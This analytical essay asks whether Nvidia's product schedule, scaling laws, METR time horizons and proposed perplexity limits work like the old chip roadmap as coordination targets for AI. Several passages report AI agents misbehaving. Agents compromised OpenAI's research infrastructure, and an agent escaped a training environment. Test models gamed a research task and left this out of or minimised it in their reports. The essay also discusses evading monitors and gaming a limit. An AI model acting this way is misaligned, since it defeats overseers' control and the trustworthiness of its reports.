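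The ITRS could only try to prevent this kind of mismatch by giving every supplier the same date, but Nvidia can also pay suppliers to be ready. Peddie reports that customers' orders for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin would come to $1 trillion through 2027, and orders on that scale let Nvidia commit to buying memory and packaging well in advance. In the earlier example of two suppliers, one that hurried alone earned $7 million instead of $10 million. If Nvidia promised to pay a supplier $12 million for early delivery whatever the other supplier did, that supplier would gain by hurrying, and Nvidia would bear the risk that the other was late.

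The companies do not publish the contracts that determine how much of the risk moves. A customer may be able to delay an order or switch to a later chip, but an order is still a much stronger commitment than a voluntary ITRS target.

The loss from a late part also falls on different companies than in the roadmap years, when most of it fell on suppliers who had prepared too early. Now a memory shortage leaves Nvidia with processors it cannot finish, and a late power connection leaves a data-centre owner with chips it cannot switch on. Suppose the owner has bought $10 billion of chips and the power is three months late. Performance per dollar has been rising by about 49 percent a year, so the same money would then buy about 10 percent more computing power. The delay costs the owner almost $1 billion in value, not counting lost revenue. The loss is smaller when computing power is scarce, because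 old chips keep their price. Huang told the 2026 conference that rents for Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere chips were going up.

Nvidia's schedule does much less than the ITRS did to organise research. The ITRS marked unsolved problems with red cells, but Nvidia's slide lists products the company intends to sell, and a company has little reason to advertise problems it has not solved. The slide also covers only the next two or three years, which would have been far too little warning for replacing the insulating layer, an effort that took nine years.

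One company can also change its schedule without asking anyone, whereas hundreds of experts had to agree on the ITRS. That makes Nvidia's schedule quicker to correct but leaves suppliers more exposed to one company's mistakes. The main protection comes from Nvidia customers such as Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres and can use more of them if Nvidia is late. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Blackwell Ultra. The comparison favours Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which leaves out the kind of profit margin that Nvidia charges. Even so, it shows why slowing down would be riskier for Nvidia than its market share might suggest.

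### More spending or better chips?

The best-known curve in AI hardware tracks the whole industry's sales, not Nvidia's product dates. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin.

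Total computing power, unlike the number of components on a chip, also grows when companies buy more of the same chips, so this differs from Moore's law, even though people sometimes call it a new one.

Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to separate the two. The group estimated spending on each type of chip from 2023 to 2025, in constant dollars, and how much performance each dollar bought. Adding up its quarterly figures gives about $39 billion of spending in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives the growth in computing power sold:

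| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |
| 2023 to 2025 | × 5.0 | × 2.35 | × 11.9 |

On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling equally, spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth over the two years and better value for one-third. Spending accounted for about 85 percent of the growth from 2023 to 2024, when most buyers were still getting Hopper chips, but only 43 percent the following year, when they moved to Blackwell.

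The largest individual computers show a similar split. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance grew about 2.5 times a year and cost about 1.9 times, so higher spending accounted for roughly 70 percent of the growth in performance.

Not all of the improvement in value comes from better transistors. Chip makers can also gain speed by using less precise numbers. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is smaller than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia promised that a Rubin rack would reach 3.6 exaflops with 4-bit numbers and 1.2 with 8-bit numbers. A company that can run its models at the lower precision would therefore get three times as many calculations from the same machine. Halving the number of bits explains a factor of two, and Nvidia's extra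 attention to 4-bit circuits explains the remaining factor of 1.5.

Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar mostly remove this effect by multiplying the number of calculations by the number of bits in each. Its chip sales figures also avoid it, because they are usually given as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips, with all chips compared on their 8-bit speed. The 2.5-fold growth therefore owes little to the switch to 4-bit numbers. Advertised speeds, which include that switch, have risen faster, but that growth will be harder to sustain because engineers cannot keep halving the number of bits for long. Developers are also slow to adopt new formats, taking three to four years in past cycles.

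Google's recent growth in computing power came mostly from buying more chips. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore only about 21 percent more powerful.

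Better chips matter more for running AI agents. An agent builds up a long history as it works, and to produce each new token the chip has to read both the model and that history from memory, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Li's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Ordinary 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from hardware better suited to agents, which a count of calculations per second would miss.

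Nvidia's figures vary widely with the choice of measure. The company promised in 2025 that a Rubin rack would be about three times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times as much output per megawatt in tests on coding agents. Both could be accurate, since power use, memory and software all affect the second figure. But Nvidia chose and ran the tests, and "up to" means most results were lower.

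### When money, memory or power runs short

A trend that depends largely on spending can continue only if the spending keeps growing. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is $740 billion, about 1.8 times what the four spent in 2025. The money pays for buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and some of it is unrelated to AI. If the total kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.4 trillion in 2028.

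The companies have already committed to much of the future spending. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that these four and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years. Paying for it is getting harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Companies often borrow to build things that will earn money later, so this does not make a crash inevitable, but lenders now influence how fast computing power grows. Epoch AI argues that speeding up the build-out from here would take "dramatic economic changes".

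If spending on chips stayed flat and performance per dollar kept rising by 49 percent a year, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 21 months instead of every nine. Growth in the total installed would slow more gradually, because companies would still be adding new chips to the old ones. If the total had been growing steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, and ignoring chips that owners retire, it would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. After three years the world would have about five times as much computing power as at the start, instead of about 16 times.

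Even that may be too optimistic, because chip makers and their suppliers pay for research out of sales. If keeping up the pace of improvement requires a bigger research budget every year, as it did for chip density, flat sales would eventually slow the improvement too. If AI made research cheaper, companies could keep improving their chips on a budget that had stopped growing.

When buyers have money but memory makers cannot expand quickly, the extra spending pushes up prices. Total spending would then keep rising while fewer new chips arrived. A fab takes about two years to build, so memory makers cannot increase supply within one of Nvidia's yearly product cycles.

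Power could limit growth for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past growth to 2030 and found that the leading system would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. An owner with a fixed power supply cannot keep adding chips, and would do better to replace old ones with models that do more work per watt. A power shortage would therefore slow the growth of total computing power but make customers more eager for Nvidia's next product, giving Nvidia more reason to keep to its schedule.

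### Does demand drive the build-out instead?

Demand may be enough to explain all of this without a schedule, because companies are buying every chip they can get. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would catch up with supply within about 18 months even if suppliers started with five times as much capacity as they needed.

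The estimate of demand is rough because it relies on indirect measures, such as the number of tokens Google processes and how heavily software engineers at Meta and Apple use AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that process those tokens are, and a small model needs far less computing power per token. Epoch AI also found that at the end of 2025 the world's Blackwell chips alone could probably have served all existing traffic with a large open model, if the requests were not too long.

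Chip sales give firmer evidence, and they show that the amount companies spend does not follow Nvidia's release dates. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar improved at only about 6 percent a year, yet quarterly spending rose about sevenfold, from $3.8 billion to $27 billion. Almost all of it went on chips from existing generations, whereas buyers responding mainly to Nvidia's new products should have bought cautiously until Blackwell arrived. Spending growth then slowed in 2025, just as the new generation offered much more performance per dollar.

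The dates seem to affect what companies buy and what suppliers prepare for. A memory maker may know that demand for AI is enormous but not whether to build the stacks for Rubin Ultra in 2026 or 2028. It can learn that from the schedule, much as a resist maker could learn from the ITRS which line width to work on. In this respect Nvidia's slide is a coordination target, even if every chip on it would have sold anyway.

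Chip buyers also have to forecast demand, because a company that orders chips for 2027 does not yet know how much its own customers will want to use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The build-out therefore depends heavily on what managers at these five companies expect AI to be able to do, and on what each company thinks the other four will spend.

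## Do forecasts of AI capability become targets for the companies that build it?

A forecast about AI can affect whether it comes true. An investor who expects human-level AI in five years has a reason to fund a data centre that would look like a reckless investment if the technology were 30 years away. Researchers choose a field and an employer partly by where they expect progress. A company that plans to reach a new capability in four years will consider itself behind if it hears that its rivals are two years away, even though nobody has built it yet.

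In April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They think this can be useful, because a forecast that becomes a shared target helps firms, investors and governments coordinate, as Moore's law did for chips.

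But all the evidence they give for the comparison comes from the chip industry. They quote Moore's 1996 remark that the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, and they cite the 1994 US roadmap. Neither is strong evidence even for that industry, because Moore's remark describes what executives had in mind, and chip makers moved faster than the roadmap projected. The passage names no AI company that changed its spending or plans because of a forecast.

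AGI forecasts also vary too much for companies to coordinate around them. According to the same review, some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, prediction markets centre on the 2030s, and the latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A resist maker in 1999 could prepare for 130-nanometre lines in 2002, but nobody can order equipment for AGI that might arrive at any time in the next 20 years. Forecasters have also moved their dates earlier as AI has improved, so the forecasts seem to follow progress more than they drive it.

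Narrower forecasts are better candidates for targets. To work as the chip roadmap was supposed to, a forecast needs to provide a number that many firms share. Firms that depend on one another then have to plan by that number, adjust their spending to meet it, and lose something if they miss it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and the error, called the loss, is higher when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Developers train a series of small models, plot the loss of each, and find a smooth curve that they can extend to estimate the loss of much larger models.

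Researchers at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 1.69 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would have a loss of 1.81, or 0.12 above the floor. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times as much computing power.

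The formula has no year in it. How soon a developer gets there depends on how quickly it can add computing power:

| Yearly growth in computing power for training | Time to reach 100 times as much |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years |
| 2.5 times | 5 years |
| 4 times | 3.3 years |

The middle row uses the rate at which the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing, though a single company's training runs may grow faster or slower.

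A scaling law predicts the result of a given amount of spending. Moore's law instead gave a date, and companies had to find out how much they would need to spend to meet it. Over four decades, the research effort required grew to 18 times its original level.

Companies do plan with scaling laws. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. A developer with such a scaling law can decide how to split its budget between a bigger model and more data before it commits to an expensive run. Scaling laws probably also make investors more willing to pay for data centres, because few kinds of research offer returns that look so predictable. However, customers do not pay for a lower loss, and these laws do not predict which new skills will come with one. They also cover only the first stage of training. Much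 of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

A scaling law is a weak target for coordinating an industry. The general shape of the curve is public, but each company fits its own curve to its own methods and data. A memory maker plans by the orders it receives and does not need to know the law's exponent. If a company's model falls short of its curve, the company has wasted some computing power and probably has a bug to find, but it has not missed a date that anyone else was relying on.

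### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a trend that includes dates. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

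On METR's original tasks, from March 2025, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, or a factor of ten a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a full working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

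The METR graph is the closest thing in AI to Moore's original graph. People in the industry know it well, so they share at least a trend line, if not a specific number. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and business people posting it repeatedly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

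There is much less evidence that companies plan or train towards it. Epoch AI notes that AI companies explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, and found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of those subjects. This training should also raise a model's time horizon, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. But companies would want good programming models regardless of METR, because customers pay for them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark, but it does not say that this has happened with METR's tasks.

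The idea behind the measure has spread to AI companies. OpenAI now sorts its researchers' requests to AI agents by how long a person would take, and tracks how often the agents succeed in each group. This measures progress, but no AI company has published a plan to reach a certain horizon by a certain month or tied a budget to one. Missing the trend would do a company little harm beyond making it look worse on a graph. It would lose customers if its models were worse than a rival's, but that would happen even if no one had plotted the trend.

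A time horizon is also harder to plan by than a line width. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62.

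Each doubling of the time horizon can also represent a different amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A research manager who planned for three more doublings would not know how much work they would take.

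### OpenAI's automated researcher

Companies also set dates for themselves. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman added. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so from the start they were both a target and a forecast, depending on who described them.

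On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean AI that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

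On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI published new figures in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. These results fit the definition only because it allows for human direction without saying how much.

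OpenAI wrote that definition and also judged whether it had met it. The semiconductor roadmap was stricter, since a new generation counted as in production only when two manufacturers were shipping it. Expectations for the intern also seem to have been higher earlier. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, published six months before the deadline, described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. The September definition does not mention discoveries, although the earlier wording may have been the website's rather than OpenAI's.

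The date may still have changed what OpenAI did. AI Productivity cites an MIT Technology Review report that the company had refocused its whole research operation on the goal and moved resources to it. Though second-hand, this is better evidence of a target affecting spending than any available for scaling laws or time horizons.

OpenAI interrupted some of its work despite the deadline. On July 20, less than seven weeks before it announced success, it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 percent. Researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the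 drop. A company that can redirect its computers within a week has more ways to meet a deadline than a chip maker whose lithography machine is late.

Missing the date for its automated intern would have embarrassed OpenAI somewhat, though Altman had already softened this by saying OpenAI might fail. No supplier had built anything that would sit idle without the intern. By contrast, if Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is late, data-centre owners will have halls of idle cooling equipment. OpenAI's orders for computing power do bind other companies, but those orders depend on its money and customers and would probably be about as large with a different research date. There is also no sign that OpenAI's rivals changed their plans to match the dates.

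Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. Unlike a research goal, which a company has a reason to announce early, a safety threshold gives it a reason to delay saying the threshold has been met, although investors might be pleased to hear it.

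### Research without a fab

The chip industry's target mattered most when a company would have preferred to go more slowly, or could not go faster until its suppliers were ready. By contrast, an AI researcher with a new training method can test it as soon as GPUs are free. If it works, the company can use it in its next model without waiting 14 to 20 weeks for wafers or for anyone outside the company to be ready. If AI makes this research cheaper, an AI developer can use much more of the saving than a chip company could to go faster, and a published target date would not slow it down.

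The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence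 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

No published schedule required Anthropic to double its pace. If it really has done so, it was because it was able to, much as chip makers reached 130 nanometres a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap.

Computing power could replace the fab as the thing everyone waits for. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this worry, in which research is already limited by how many experiments a company has the computing power to run, but that computing power may still become the limit later. Under Amdahl's law, if AI could not shorten half of the original research time, doing the other half instantly would only just double the pace, so a real doubling means the fixed part is less than half. If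 the fixed part is a quarter, the pace can rise at most fourfold. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Progress in AI would then depend more closely on deliveries of chips and electricity, which do follow a schedule.

Ideas may be another limit. In October 2026, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI reported a test of whether models can invent a training method by themselves, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then picked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and were told to find a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

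Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from breaking the task's rules. After the researchers corrected for both, the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not usefully improve performance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, and Astra did best by rebuilding part of it from memory. Its result still fell short of the original paper's, which suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

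Owen and Bye tested only one invention, which people had already made. Many human teams given the same 3,000 hours would also have produced nothing. Still, the result is easier to reconcile with METR's finding than it first appears. Anthropic's researchers can work much faster if AI writes their code and runs their experiments while they choose what to try. In that case, the pace still depends on people having good ideas, and it would rise again if models could supply those too.

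### When a measure becomes the target

A common objection to numerical targets is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. Sarma and colleagues describe how this has happened with AI benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, after which the leading models' scores bunched together and the test barely distinguished them. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time, so the questions were quite possibly in its training data. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one it released.

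Owen and Bye saw the same thing within a single experiment. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own.

Chip makers' node names gradually stopped matching any real dimension once they became useful for advertising. But customers could always check the quantity behind Moore's law, for example by testing whether a 64-megabit memory chip stored 64 million bits. When a company trains its models to do well on a test of research skill, the models may get better at research or only at taking the test, and customers can't tell which from the score.

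Time horizons have a milder form of the problem. A model that has practised on thousands of checkable programming tasks really is better at programming, but its longer horizon is weaker evidence of its ability at other work. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

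The gap looks larger still inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimate for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratio was 33. He inferred the METR-based estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than directly from METR's tests, and some of the requests that OpenAI's researchers make may be impossible for anyone to fulfil. He also found that the gap grew between June and October, as one would expect if companies were training mainly on benchmark-like tasks, but researchers who trust their agents more may also be giving them messier work.

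METR can keep the measure useful by adding new tasks, as it did in November. But it found in January that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, so each new set also changes what a doubling means. The quantity behind Moore's law also changed over the years, so chip planners wrote down a definition of a node and a date for each one. An AI company planning for a 170-hour horizon in September 2027 would first have to decide which tasks to count.

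## Could AI companies agree on a pace?

Chip makers negotiated their roadmap to keep progress up, but in late 2026 AI companies began to discuss negotiating a limit that would hold it back. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the best-known proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they propose a series of limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards.

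The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where that limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

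### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI's many methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

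To measure perplexity, developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between about three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, for a perplexity of about 1.9. A perfect model would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.15 and 0.63, which is the loss that scaling laws predict. Lower loss is better, so a limit on capability is a value that a model's loss may not fall below.

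overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's values. The company measured them on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The last two columns follow from the logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
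| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. For 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

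The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4's. If the second divides it into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token, at the edge of the range that concerns Pachocki. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

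A harder problem is that language models already predict text better than people do, so a perplexity score cannot show how far a model's other abilities exceed human ones, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Nobody can say in advance which capabilities a given score will bring, either, so a first limit of 0.70 would be a guess. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

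Pachocki would keep the limit in place until researchers reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Unlike the chip roadmap, which set a date for engineers to find a solution, a limit of this kind would have no fixed end date. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

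### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It included Anthropic's loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. AI companies rarely share these curves. Kaplan also said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data.

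Kaplan's main objection is that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only the first stage of training, called pretraining, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
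|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan on this point. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. But loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, which makes a limit on loss more restrictive now than it would have been in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

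A company could also make its score worse on purpose. Kaplan argues that changes in training could raise a model's loss without making it less capable, with almost no downside for the developer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a strange tokenizer or an unusual mix of training data.

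Kaplan's third concern is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A flawed training task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several, so Faisal goes too far in saying Kaplan thinks the limit would not work. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance. Pachocki had already written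 of "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest.

### A schedule and a ceiling

Chip suppliers had a good reason to be on time when they expected the others to be, but an AI company that expects its rivals to respect a ceiling has a reason to break it, because it would then have the best model on the market.

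Suppose two AI companies have agreed on a limit. The table gives one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, with invented figures:

| | The other company keeps the limit | The other company exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps the limit | 10 | 4 |
| This company exceeds it | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by exceeding the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore exceed it and earn $7 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each would have earned by keeping to it. A believable date could be enough for chip suppliers, but here a company that fully believes its rival's promise still gains $4 billion by breaking its own.

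An expected penalty of more than $4 billion would remove the temptation to exceed the limit. The fine must be above $8 billion if an auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching a company that does so, and above $40 billion if the chance is 10 percent.

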